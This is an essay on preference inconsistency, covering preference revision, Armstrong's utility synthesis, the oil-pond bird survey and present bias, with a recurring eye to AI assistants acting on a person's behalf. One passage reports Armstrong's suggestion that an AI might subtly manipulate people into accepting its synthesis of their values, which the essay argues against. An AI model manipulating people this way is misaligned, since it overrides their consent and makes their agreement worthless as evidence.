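In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) explains Hansson's model with an example about restaurants. Someone prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She can make her preferences consistent again by reversing either of the original two, but one choice ranks the Chinese restaurant first and the other ranks the Bangladeshi one first. Hansson's model can break such ties with a set of preferences that should change last, but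 someone has to supply that set.

In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) use a ranking of the preferences themselves, an idea they credit to the economist Amartya Sen. Their method starts with the new preference, here Chinese over Afghan, and adds back the old ones in order of importance, skipping any that would create a cycle. If preferring Afghan to Bangladeshi matters more to the diner than preferring Bangladeshi to Chinese, the method ranks the restaurants Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi. If it matters less, the ranking is Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. If the two old preferences matter equally, the method drops both and keeps only the new one.

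Haret and Wallner prove a result similar to the entrenchment theorem. Under certain conditions, any method that satisfies their four postulates works as if it followed a ranking of this kind. They say their aim is only to ensure that people make such choices coherently, not to determine which choice is right.

The conditions matter because even a clear ranking of preferences by importance can have odd effects. Suppose someone ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D. Her preference for A over B matters most to her, B over C matters less, and C over D matters least. If she comes to prefer D to A, she drops C over D and gets the ranking D, A, B, C. But if she also comes to prefer C to A, she can no longer keep both A over B and B over C. She drops B over C, which lets her keep C over D, and her new ranking is C, D, A, B. She has kept her least important preference even though she gave up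 a more important one.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons why she should keep as many old preferences as possible. Changing preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of reasoning she may have forgotten, and stable preferences help her make plans and remain the same person. But he accepts that she may have a good reason to change more than consistency requires. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, whatever made her prefer Chinese to Afghan may also be a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi. Similarly, if the shopper gives up bacon because of how pigs suffer, she should probably reconsider eggs too.

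### Firmness and strength

An entrenchment ordering shows which preference to give up first, but not how much the person cares about each option. For example, someone may prefer tea to coffee only slightly but never change her mind about it, while a smoker may crave cigarettes intensely but be glad to lose the craving.

A preference or belief can also be firm without good reason. Grüne-Yanoff notes that preferences driven by appetite or addiction can be very hard to remove, even when a person accepts that she should give them up. An AI that measured how strongly people resist changing each preference would therefore rank many addictions near the top. The shopper may hold Permission firmly because she has good reasons, or because her parents served meat every day. Under Gärdenfors's definition, only the belief's usefulness in her thinking would count, but an AI that observes her reluctance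 to give it up cannot easily tell usefulness from habit.

The survival rule also does not allow compromise, because it removes whole judgments. Many people in the shopper's position would instead eat less meat or pay more for meat from better farms.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, proposed a method in 2019 meant to turn one person's preferences at a particular time into a single utility function. The method takes account of how strong each preference is and allows compromise between them.

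The method starts with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two versions of a situation within a person's mental picture of it, where the versions differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Because these pictures are part of how a person thinks, they may contain information that her behaviour does not. Armstrong accepts that he has chosen to assume that partial preferences count as her preferences. An AI could learn about them by asking her short hypothetical questions, but it should avoid long descriptions that might change her mind.

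The AI then combines the partial preferences in several steps.

1. It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover every possible situation.
2. It puts the results on a common scale and weights them by how intensely the person holds them.
3. It adds them together.
4. It uses her meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights. If she wants to be more generous, for example, her generous preferences count for more.
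5. It lets her meta-preferences about the method change the method itself.

Armstrong suggests combining preferences about what kind of person to be with a different formula, one close to taking the lowest score, so that a large gain on one preference cannot easily make up for a disaster on another.

The process changes preferences that rest on false beliefs. Whether farmed animals suffer is therefore decided by evidence. The shopper's attachment to the answer does not count, though it could under an entrenchment ordering. But the process does not remove bad values, so a bigoted person would get a bigoted utility function.

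With this compromise, the shopper might buy meat less often, or only from farms where animals suffer less. Many people would be content with that. But buying a particular piece of meat is either permissible or not, and the compromise does not show which of her moral judgments is wrong.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong said he wants a utility function because it is stable. He expects that people who can alter their own minds will face pressure to make their preferences consistent, and he would rather start from a good utility function than let preferences drift towards an unknown one. He aims only for an "adequate" synthesis, which is messier than reflective equilibrium (a state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree) but keeps more of her preferences. The easiest way to reach reflective equilibrium is to have very simple preferences, or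 to be indifferent to everything, so aiming for it might discard much of what she values.

### A world of smiles

Armstrong illustrates how to add preferences with 100 people and 101 possible worlds, one for each number of people smiling. Someone thinks that more smiles are always better, but also finds it creepy when 95 or more people smile. Under the first preference, a world with n smiles scores 2n − 100. Under the second, a world with up to 94 smiles scores 0, and each smile beyond 94 takes off 2 points.

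To put the preferences on a common scale, Armstrong divides each by the gap between its best score and its average score. This gap is 100 for the liking for smiles and about 0.42 for the dislike of creepiness. After scaling, each smile adds 0.02 points, and each smile beyond 94 also subtracts about 4.8. With equal weights, the best world has 94 smiles. The best number rises to 100 only if the dislike of creepiness has less than about 0.4 per cent of the weight of the liking for smiles.

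This seems a sensible compromise, and it does not depend much on the scale. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst scores also gives 94 smiles if the weights are equal.

The scale matters much more if both preferences are reversed, so that someone thinks fewer smiles are better but also likes it when nearly everyone smiles. The best world is then at one of the extremes. On Armstrong's scale, it is the world where nobody smiles, unless the preference for near-universal smiling has more than 1.93 times the weight of the other preference. If we instead divide by the gap between the best and worst scores, the threshold is 1. At a relative weight of 1.5, switching from Armstrong's scale to this one therefore changes the best world from one where nobody smiles to one where everybody does.

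Armstrong offers the example only to show how to combine preferences when there is no other information. He thinks the proper approach is to ask why the person has these preferences. She may like smiles because they show that people are happy, and find universal smiling creepy because she suspects that something is forcing people to smile. If everyone were smiling sincerely, she might have no objection.

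### Objections to the synthesis

In the discussion of Armstrong's proposal, Wei Dai objected to the first step, which extends partial preferences to every situation. He values positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He did not see how standard machine learning could solve such a difficult philosophical problem. He suggested that people seem to extend their concepts by doing philosophy, so an AI might have to learn to do the same.

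Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what the concepts in a person's mental pictures refer to. He agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. The problem is no easier at that stage. The shopper formed her judgment about suffering with pigs and cows in mind, and an AI would have to decide what she means by pain before it could apply that judgment to shrimps.

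Another reader argued that once designers have chosen a model of a person and a method for learning her values, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed and said this was partly why he talks about constructing a utility function instead of learning one. He suggested describing the result as a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties in what people want.

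That frank answer makes "adequate" hard to test. The shopper's preferences can rule out some results, such as one that makes her indifferent to pain, but they may not determine whether her utility function should have her give up meat or eat it on Sundays. Armstrong hopes that different versions of the method will all avoid disasters, which is a reasonable aim for a safe AI, but a repair that avoids disaster can still involve choosing values for her.

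### Do meta-preferences end the regress?

To leave such choices to the person, Armstrong relies mainly on her meta-preferences. Suppose the shopper wants her principles to count for more than her habits. The AI can then give less weight to her habit of buying bacon, and the repair would be her own. But she may also distrust clever arguments that condemn what nearly everyone does. To settle this conflict, the AI needs to know which meta-preference she wants to prevail. If her views on that question also conflict, it needs a preference at a still higher level, and few people have preferences at that level.

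To end the regress, Armstrong has the AI default to the standard method for combining the highest-level preferences, even if some of them are against using that method. Each meta-preference can apply only to preferences below it, because otherwise a preference could increase its own weight. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it would add to its own weight. Armstrong calls some of his choices arbitrary, and compares them to giving a racing car four wheels, a cockpit and a motor before letting an AI finish the design.

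Unless the shopper has a view about which default to use, the designer's choice of default can determine the outcome. Suppose her trust in principles has a weight of 3 and her distrust of clever arguments has a weight of 2. If the AI adds them with opposite signs, that leaves a net weight of 1 in favour of her principles, which may be too small to change what she eats. If the AI followed only the stronger meta-preference, her habits might lose all their weight and she would give up meat.

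Designers may also want to overrule some meta-preferences. Wei Dai worried that many people have terrible ones, and Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but someone has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible.

The regress does not always cause trouble. If the shopper wants to follow her principles and has no higher-level preference against doing so, the AI can stop there. It can also stop at an entrenchment ordering that she has examined and accepts. The regress causes trouble when her higher-level preferences conflict or do not cover the case, which seems most likely when she could not settle the original conflict herself.

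She might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that people will tend to say no when an AI tells them what they really prefer, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in the process, and even that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting the result if its designers were confident that it was safe. One reader asked why the AI should not simply let people change the result. This seems the better policy, because being able to say no gives the shopper some protection against a default she would not have chosen, and her agreement is no evidence that the repair reflects her own preferences if the AI manipulated her into giving it.

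## Paying to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

People's answers to different questions can also be too similar to reconcile easily. In 1991, economists asked shoppers in Georgia how much they would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in oil. Those who read about 200,000 birds offered hardly any more than those who read about 2,000.

### The bird survey

The survey grew out of a legal dispute. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans would never visit the polluted coast but might still have cared about it. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls this passive use value, which is what people would give up to protect a place that neither they nor perhaps anyone else will visit. Economists generally can't infer this value from market prices, so they ask people how much they would pay, a method called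 contingent valuation. In 1989, a US court ruled that damages for pollution could include losses of passive use value if someone could measure them reliably.

Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether surveys could do that. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues had 1,205 people at two shopping malls fill in a questionnaire about open ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die. Nets over the ponds would prevent this, but oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each shopper read that either about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year, out of 8.5 million in the region, and wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets.

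| Birds saved each year | Mean answer | Median answer | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

Answers within each group varied so much that these means are imprecise. A rough calculation from the spread of answers suggests that the true difference between the first and last groups could be anywhere from minus $21 to plus $37. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted two statistical models that accounted for the shoppers' ages, attitudes and hunting habits. One gave means of $59, $59 and $71. The other gave $81, $80 and $123. The rise from $80 to $123 was just significant at the 10 per cent level, but the first model fitted the data better. Even in the second model, the mean rose by only about 50 per cent from the first group to the last, while the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

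The team discarded 29 per cent of the questionnaires, mostly because the shopper gave no figure or wrote zero as a protest. It also discarded any sum above a quarter of the shopper's income. But only 18 people broke the limits on very large sums, and other ways of cleaning the data gave much the same result.

Exxon stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable. But Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, has written that the company did not pressure them, and Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass this simple test.

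### Scaling up and scaling down

If every bird counts equally, saving 200,000 is worth 100 times as much as saving 2,000. Someone who uses this assumption to make the three answers consistent can keep only one of them and must calculate the other two from it.

| Answer kept | Value of one bird | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for 2,000 | 4 cents | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
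| $78 for 20,000 | 0.39 cents | $7.80 | $78 | $780 |
| $88 for 200,000 | 0.044 cents | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 |

If we scale up from the smallest group of birds, a household would pay $8,000 a year for one environmental project, which few could afford. If we scale down from the largest group, saving 2,000 birds is worth less than a dollar to each household. That amount is still generous when added up over a whole country, even if it sounds callous. If 100 million households each valued a bird at 0.044 cents, saving one bird would be worth $44,000. At 4 cents per household, it would be worth $4 million.

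Another way to make the three answers consistent, without changing any of them, is to treat them as payments for taking part in a good cause. On this view, a person pays about $80 to do her share for wildlife, and the number of birds has little effect on the amount. But suppose one charity asks her for $80 to save 2,000 birds and another asks for $80 to save 200,000. If she is paying only to take part, she has no reason to prefer the second charity, and few people would accept that about themselves.

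The answers may not need repairing. Each shopper answered only one question, so none contradicted herself. The three versions also describe different outcomes, unlike the two wordings of the disease problem. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 can satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which do not require utility to rise in proportion to the number of birds.

Her answers conflict if someone divides up the larger project. Suppose the 200,000 birds die in 100 groups of ponds, 2,000 in each. She would give $88 to a single appeal for all the ponds. But if she received 100 separate appeals and answered each as the first group of shoppers did, she would promise $8,000 for the same nets and birds. She could resolve the conflict by scaling up from her answers about the parts or scaling down from her answer about the whole.

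### What the money might be for

It is hard to explain these answers by saying that each extra bird is worth less than the one before, as a second slice of cake is usually worth less than the first. The first 2,000 birds would have to be worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 only $8 altogether, or about a thousandth as much each. People may care less about one more duck when ducks are plentiful, but 200,000 birds are only about 2 per cent of the region's waterfowl, so the population is almost the same size after the last bird is saved as after the first.

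A simpler explanation is that some shoppers may have guessed what the nets would cost instead of saying what saving the birds was worth to them. The researchers found many people doing this in early discussion groups and added a sentence to the questionnaire to discourage it, but it may not have stopped everyone. Nets over the same ponds cost the same however many birds land there, so shoppers who were guessing the cost would have had good reason to give the same answer in all three versions. If so, their answers were not valuations of birds, and it would be a mistake to multiply or divide them.

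Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, think the question brings to mind an image of one exhausted bird, soaked in black oil and unable to escape. In their view, people's feelings about that image determine how much they offer, and the number of birds has little effect. Kahneman and his co-authors connect this with other judgments in which people neglect quantity. For example, people who look back on a painful experience give little weight to how long it lasted, and adding a period of milder pain at the end can make the whole experience seem less bad.

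Similarly, *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) distinguishes valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation. In its experiments, people who relied on feeling responded to whether there was anything to value, but much less to how much there was. People who calculated responded more steadily to the amount. This may well explain why the shoppers' answers were so similar, but, as with the coffee mugs, it does not show which answer is wrong.

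In 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people who answer such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing. A later experiment gives this some support. Kahneman and Ritov, in *Determinants of stated willingness to pay for public goods*, showed visitors to a San Francisco museum headlines about public problems, each with a proposed remedy. Some visitors said how much they would pay, and others rated how satisfying it would be to contribute. The rankings of 37 problems by payment and by satisfaction had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But payment had the same correlation with ratings of political support for each remedy, which involve no giving. The results therefore fit the moral satisfaction explanation no better than they fit Kahneman and colleagues' view that all these answers express one underlying attitude.

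If the sums express an attitude, their size may be partly arbitrary. When researchers ask people to rate the loudness of tones with any numbers they like, one listener may use numbers ten times as large as another's, although both probably hear the same thing. People may use dollars in the same way. In the museum experiment, differences between the problems explained only 4 per cent of the variation in the sums people offered. When the researchers looked only at how each person ranked the problems, that figure rose to 23 per cent.

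A companion survey on oil spills, which the bird team ran in the same malls, also suggests that the amounts people say they would pay are easy to shift. Only 3 per cent of people asked to name their own figure offered $1,000 or more, but 34 per cent of those asked whether they would pay exactly $1,000 agreed. If a suggested figure can change answers this much, neither $8,000 nor 88 cents is a reliable measure of what the birds are worth to people.

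### How much should the number matter?

The bird study influenced the rules for later surveys. In 1993, an expert panel convened by the US government's ocean agency recommended a scope test, in which one group values a smaller amount of something and a separate group values a larger amount of the same thing. The survey passes if the group with the larger amount offers to pay significantly more.

A survey can pass this test even if the increase is very small. Kahneman and colleagues describe an unpublished study of chlorinated drinking water in which the risk of death rose 600-fold and the average offer rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another study, residents of four western states offered only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of those states' wilderness areas than to protect one. Economists therefore also ask whether the response to scope is large enough.

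The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed one way to decide, the add-up test. For the birds, one group would say what it would pay to save the first 2,000. A second group would read that those birds are already safe and say what it would pay to save the other 198,000. After allowing for the money already spent, the two amounts should add up to what a third group would pay to save all 200,000. If the first group offers $80 and the third offers $88, the second should offer about $8.

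The bird study had no group like the second, so it cannot show whether people would fail this test. But Kahneman and colleagues report that people's offers change little when researchers remind them of what they already have. The second group might therefore offer about $80 again, making a total of $160 for birds that the third group valued at $88.

The add-up test allows later birds to be worth less than earlier ones, provided that the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. This makes it a fairer test of coherence than multiplication, but it does not show which answer to change when they disagree. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked only about that. When others first gave a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it among particular causes, the same protection received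 29 cents.

Economists disagree about whether better surveys would solve the problem. According to an OECD review, Jerry Hausman argued in 2012 that people who answer these surveys "invent their answers on the fly". He concluded that having no number was better than having one from contingent valuation, and preferred to rely on experts. Carson regards the surveys as a practical way to value things that have no price. Both had worked on the Exxon Valdez dispute, Hausman as a researcher for Exxon and Carson on a survey for the state of Alaska.

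Defenders of contingent valuation have often blamed weak responses to scope on poor survey design. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Boyle points out that real shoppers can compare options, whereas people in his survey saw only one number of birds. He cites a study in which people who chose among several options responded more to the amount than people in an ordinary contingent valuation survey. But he also cites evidence that surveys offering several options may exaggerate what people would really pay even more than ordinary ones do. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that better instructions can overcome weak responses to scope, which they see as a general feature of human judgment.

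Both sides could be partly right. Better surveys can make people pay attention to quantity, but the designer then has to decide how to present it. Hausman would prefer that experts set the figure instead. Their figure may be a better estimate of what the birds are worth, but it would no longer measure how much the shopper values them.

### Seeing the numbers together

A person who sees several quantities usually takes some account of them. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov told people that the populations of various species had fallen by different amounts. Participants then said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would move to restoring each species. They allotted more to popular animals and to species with larger declines.

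However, the two effects added when one would expect them to multiply. Suppose someone gives $5 for a small decline in an obscure fish, $10 for a large decline in that fish and $15 for a small decline in dolphins. If a large decline is twice as bad as a small one, she should give $30 for a large decline in dolphins. Under the pattern Kahneman and Ritov found, she would give $20, because she adds the same $5 for a large decline whatever the species. If people treat birds the same way, a shopper who saw all three numbers would pay more for 200,000 than for 2,000, but probably far less than 100 times as much. Her new answers would not match any row of the table above.

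There are good reasons to trust the answers people give after comparing the versions more than the original answers. It is hard to judge whether 200,000 birds is a large or small number without something to compare it to. Kahneman and colleagues argue that decisions made in a broader context are more likely to be stable and rational. Someone who saw all three versions might also be embarrassed that the number of birds had made so little difference to her, and if she then revised her answers, she would be correcting the inconsistency herself.

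But the effect of a comparison depends on what is being compared. In another experiment, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked people eligible for jury service to set punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company. One case involved a child seriously hurt because of a faulty safety cap, and the other involved a business fraud. People who saw only one case gave a median award of $2 million for the child's injury or $5 million for the fraud. Those who saw both gave $2.5 million for the injury and only $500,000 for the fraud.

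Many people would think it right to punish the injury more severely. It is less clear why the fraud should deserve only a tenth of its original punishment when it is judged beside an unrelated case. The punishment for the same fraud might have been more than $5 million if it had been judged beside a petty theft.

An appeal for the birds might likewise do well by itself but badly beside an appeal for cancer patients. Kahneman and Ritov paired ecological problems with public health problems. Among people who offered different sums for the two problems in a pair, 41 per cent offered more for public health. When other people had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66 per cent of the choices favoured public health. Kahneman and colleagues accept that a comparison is most likely to help if it is broad and impartially chosen. Showing people the three numbers of birds together favours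 none of those numbers, but it suggests that the number is what should matter.

### Should someone multiply for her?

Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, would say that the amount people pay should rise with the number of birds saved. A bird that drowns in oil suffers just as much whether 2,000 others drown or 200,000. Nobody can feel 100 times as sad about the larger number, so people should rely on arithmetic instead of feelings when numbers are large. On this view, a shopper who cares about one bird already has the value she needs, and multiplying only applies it consistently.

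This is a strong argument if she is paying for the sake of each bird. She would then probably agree that the number matters and that her original answer neglected it. But she may care about something else. If she wants to preserve the species, neither 2,000 nor 200,000 deaths a year may seem much of a threat to a population of 8.5 million. If she thinks it is shameful for companies to leave the ponds open, she may want to end the practice, and the same nets would end it in all three versions. She might also be paying to do her fair share. In any of these cases, multiplying would replace what she values with the theory that value is a sum over individual birds. That theory may be correct, and someone could try to persuade her of it, but it does not follow from the amount she wrote down.

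Even if she accepts the theory, it fixes only the ratio between the answers, at 100 to 1. An assistant that managed her donations would need one of the answers to turn that ratio into sums of money, and it has only the one she gave at the mall. If she had been asked about 2,000 birds and written $80, the assistant would calculate that a bird is worth 4 cents to her. If she had been asked about 200,000 and written $88, it would calculate 0.044 cents. The first figure is about 91 times the second, and which one the assistant used would depend on which questionnaire she received.

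## A smaller sum today or a larger one tomorrow: which self decides

A person can also contradict herself simply because time passes. Suppose a woman prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes and she can choose again, she takes the $100, even though nobody has reworded the offer or told her anything new.

Economists call this pattern present bias. She values any later payment at 80 per cent of its amount, however far off it is, so tomorrow's $110 is worth $88 to her now, less than $100 today. $110 in 31 days is also worth $88 to her now, but $100 in 30 days is worth only $80, so she plans to wait. On the thirtieth day, she is again comparing $100 with $88, so she takes the $100.

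The example needs the assumption that the woman cannot borrow and spends whatever she gets on the day she gets it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias* that the bias concerns when people enjoy things, not when they are paid. If she could borrow freely, she would wait for the $110 and spend some of it today.

### Three ways to discount the future

A discount function D(x) is the weight a person places today on something she will enjoy in x days. Economists and psychologists mostly use three such functions.

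- Exponential: D(x) = δ^x, where δ is a fixed daily factor no greater than 1.
- Hyperbolic: D(x) = 1/(1 + kx), where a larger k means more impatience.
- Quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(x) = β × δ^x for every later day. A β below 1 is a present bias.

Psychologists who studied animals proposed the hyperbolic formula in the 1960s and 1970s. Economists prefer the quasi-hyperbolic formula, largely because it is easier to work with. The woman in the example has a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1.

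Whether she changes her mind depends on the ratio of D(x + 1) to D(x), which measures how much one extra day of waiting matters. She waits for the $110 only if this ratio is above 100/110, or about 0.909.

| Formula | Tomorrow's weight relative to today's | Day 31's weight relative to day 30's | Does she change her mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No, she always waits |
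| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.97 | Yes, six days before the $100 is due |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Yes, on the day itself |

In the exponential formula, the ratio is δ at every delay, so it doesn't change as the two payments get closer to the present. In the other two formulas, it falls. Any formula that depends only on the delay and never produces a reversal must keep the ratio constant, so it must be exponential.

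An exponential formula would make the woman consistent, but it can fit her choice of the $100 today only if she cares almost nothing about next year. The daily factor would have to be below 0.909, so a trillion dollars in a year's time would be worth less than a tenth of a cent to her now. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that much milder impatience has the same problem. Someone who cares just 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow would have a yearly factor of 0.99^365, or 0.026, and would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year.

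### Four repairs

Economists often describe such a person as a series of selves, one for each day, each controlling only that day's choices. There are at least four ways to decide what she should get.

| Repair | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the present bias | $110 | $110 | Her choice whenever she can have money at once |
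| Let the self at each date rule | $100 | $100 | Her plan to wait |
| Bind later selves to today's plan | $100 | $110 | The choice she will want to make on day 30 |
| Seek outcomes that no self opposes | No answer | No answer | Nothing, but it leaves both pairs unranked |

Binding her later selves makes the outcome depend on which day counts as today, though it may seem the most respectful repair because it keeps both of the preferences she has today. An assistant she hires now would make her wait on the thirtieth day, but if she hired it that day instead, it would give her the $100.

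The last repair gives no answer because the self on the day of the smaller payment wants the $100, while the selves before and after it want the $110. A third option can sometimes satisfy them all. Suppose that on the thirtieth day someone advances her $61 of the $110 without interest, leaving $49 for the next day. The thirtieth day's self values this at 61 + 0.8 × 49, or $100.20, so she prefers it to $100. Her earlier selves prefer it because it totals $110, and the next day's self gets $49 instead of nothing. Rasmusen (2012) makes a similar argument about vices. If a person cannot borrow, stopping the vice and moving money from a later self to the present one can leave every self better off. But someone has to arrange the transfer and know how impatient she is. If her β were 0.7, the advance would have to be at least $77.

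### Which self economists have served

Robert Strotz, who began the modern study of the problem in the mid-1950s, took the standpoint of the person making the plan. She could bind her later selves to it or, failing that, choose the best plan they would follow. David Laibson showed in 1997 how a person who foresees her own impatience might lock her savings into assets that are hard to sell. In 1998 he and his colleagues judged saving by the Pareto criterion, which ranks one outcome above another only if some self prefers it and no self prefers the other.

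O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run criterion, which removes present bias by setting β to 1. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), they describe it as what a fully informed person would now wish for her future behaviour. They later predicted that economists would come to see it as the best single criterion, partly because the Pareto criterion often gives the same result.

The two criteria can agree, as they do when the woman puts off a chore. Suppose it would take 10 units of effort today and one more unit for each day she delays, up to a deadline in ten days. Tomorrow's 11 units feel like only 0.8 × 11, or 8.8, so she waits. She reasons the same way each day and ends up doing the chore at the deadline, when it takes 20 units. On the first day, those 20 units feel like 0.8 × 20, or 16, so even her impatient first self would rather do the chore at once than at the deadline. Her later selves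 would also be spared the work. Both criteria therefore favour doing it on the first day over doing it on the last. In the choice between $100 and $110, by contrast, the long-run criterion favours waiting and the Pareto criterion doesn't rank the two options.

The delay gets so long because each time she puts the chore off, she believes she will do it tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive, and they call someone who correctly predicts her own impatience sophisticated. A sophisticated person would do this chore within the first three days, because she knows how long she would otherwise leave it. But foresight can do harm when the activity is a pleasure, because if she knows she will give in to a temptation eventually, she has less reason to hold out now.

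Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer suggested in 2001 that such behaviour may need no repair. In their model, a person cares about the temptations she faces as well as what she ends up with. Suppose waiting is worth 110 to the woman and taking the money is worth 100, but the temptation of having $100 within reach has a strength of 30. Taking the money then scores 130 and waiting scores 110, so she takes it. Her well-being is the score of her choice minus the strength of the temptation, which is 100. Without the offer of $100, it would have been 110. If the temptation has a strength of only 8, she waits, because waiting scores 110 and taking the money scores 108, but resisting the temptation lowers her well-being by 8, to 102. In both cases she would be better off if nobody had offered her the $100, and her preferences are consistent once they cover the offers she faces.

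This is like counting the wording as relevant in the disease problem, and it has a similar drawback. If what she passes up matters to her, refusing an offer herself is different from having an assistant refuse it for her, so her own choices cannot fully show which offers the assistant should refuse.

The economist Douglas Bernheim would disregard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options when she made it. He and Antonio Rangel argued in 2004 that some choices by addicts meet this test. Addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that forecasts rewards, so cues linked to a drug make its rewards seem larger than they are. There is much less evidence that ordinary impatience involves a misunderstanding. Without such evidence, Bernheim would count both the patient and the impatient choice, and his and Rangel's rule leaves the options unranked.

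### Is it arbitrary to favour the planner?

Critics of paternalism object that the woman's choices don't show that the patient ones reflect her true preferences. She could be described as someone who values $110 tomorrow more than $100 today but gives in to impulse, or as someone who knows how to live in the moment but becomes too cautious when she plans. Both descriptions use the same β and δ and predict the same choices.

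If she discounts hyperbolically, even her long-run preferences are unclear. With a k of 0.25, a month ahead she would choose $100 over $101 a day later, because the extra day makes the $101 worth only $98 to her. A year ahead she would choose the $101. Someone would have to decide how far ahead to ask her. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that nearly all the inconsistency comes from a preference for now over any later time, so asking a day ahead is enough. Some experiments that add a delay to every payment support this view, finding little departure from exponential discounting. But O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that researchers have seldom compared the formulas directly.

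The self who acts may also know more than the self who plans. Read (2006), in *Which side are you on?*, considers a dieter who orders tiramisu after promising not to. He may be weak-willed, or he may have only now realised how appealing the tiramisu is. Whether he later regrets ordering it does not show which is true, because regret also changes with time. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research in which people who indulged regretted it soon afterwards, but after enough time the people with regrets were those who had been prudent.

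Galperti and Strulovici go further in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (2013), arguing that a fully forward-looking person must be inconsistent over time. In their view, she should care about her overall well-being on every future day, not just that day's pleasures. The woman's preferences can arise this way. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.8 to her overall well-being tomorrow, 0.16 to that of the day after, and to each later day a fifth of the weight of the day before it. Tomorrow's well-being already includes 0.8 of any pleasure on the following day. A pleasure two days away therefore counts for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.8, and a pleasure on any later day also counts for 0.8. She has a present bias of exactly 0.8 without any weakness of will. This does not show that people's impatience usually arises this way, but it does mean that an observer cannot take the inconsistency itself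 as proof of a mistake.

The best reply to the critics is to compare policies instead of single choices. Suppose the woman will get the same offer on each of three days. If she takes the $100 every time, the series is worth 100 + 80 + 80, or $260, to her on the first day. If she waits every time, she receives $110 on each of the next three days, which is worth 3 × 88, or $264. The advantage of waiting grows with the number of offers. If the offers have no known end, each of her selves, however impatient, prefers always waiting to always taking the money. A critic who says one could just as well favour the impatient self has to explain why she should follow a policy that this self likes less.

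The reply is limited because each self would prefer a third policy, which is to take the money today and start waiting tomorrow. It also does not apply to a one-time offer. Gold (2021) suggests that a person might go further if the self at a particular moment identifies with the person over time and treats that person as the one who acts. Resisting temptation is then rational at that moment, not just in hindsight. If the woman thinks of herself in this way, removing her present bias follows a meta-preference of her own. Otherwise, a designer who removes it has chosen that standpoint for her.

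The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that the person over time has such authority. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is largely psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character traits. These connections weaken over the years, so it need not be irrational to care less about one's distant future. But he added that harming one's later self, for example by starting to smoke as a boy, could then be morally wrong in the way that harming another person is.

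Parfit's argument gives little support to present bias. A woman is almost as closely connected to herself tomorrow as to herself today, so a discount of 20 per cent for the first day's delay, with no further discount for the next month, does not match how that connection weakens. His argument does count against binding later selves to today's plan. If a self 30 years from now is partly like another person, today's self needs a better reason for controlling her than having come first.

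### Do people choose to be bound?

A commitment device restricts its user's own later choices, as an account they cannot draw on does. Demand for such devices would suggest that people side with their patient selves. In an experiment on the Philippine island of Mindanao, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current or former customers of a local bank. According to Reason's *Commit Yourself*, one question offered 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and another offered the smaller sum in six months. The bank then offered 710 of these customers an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, and 202 people opened one.

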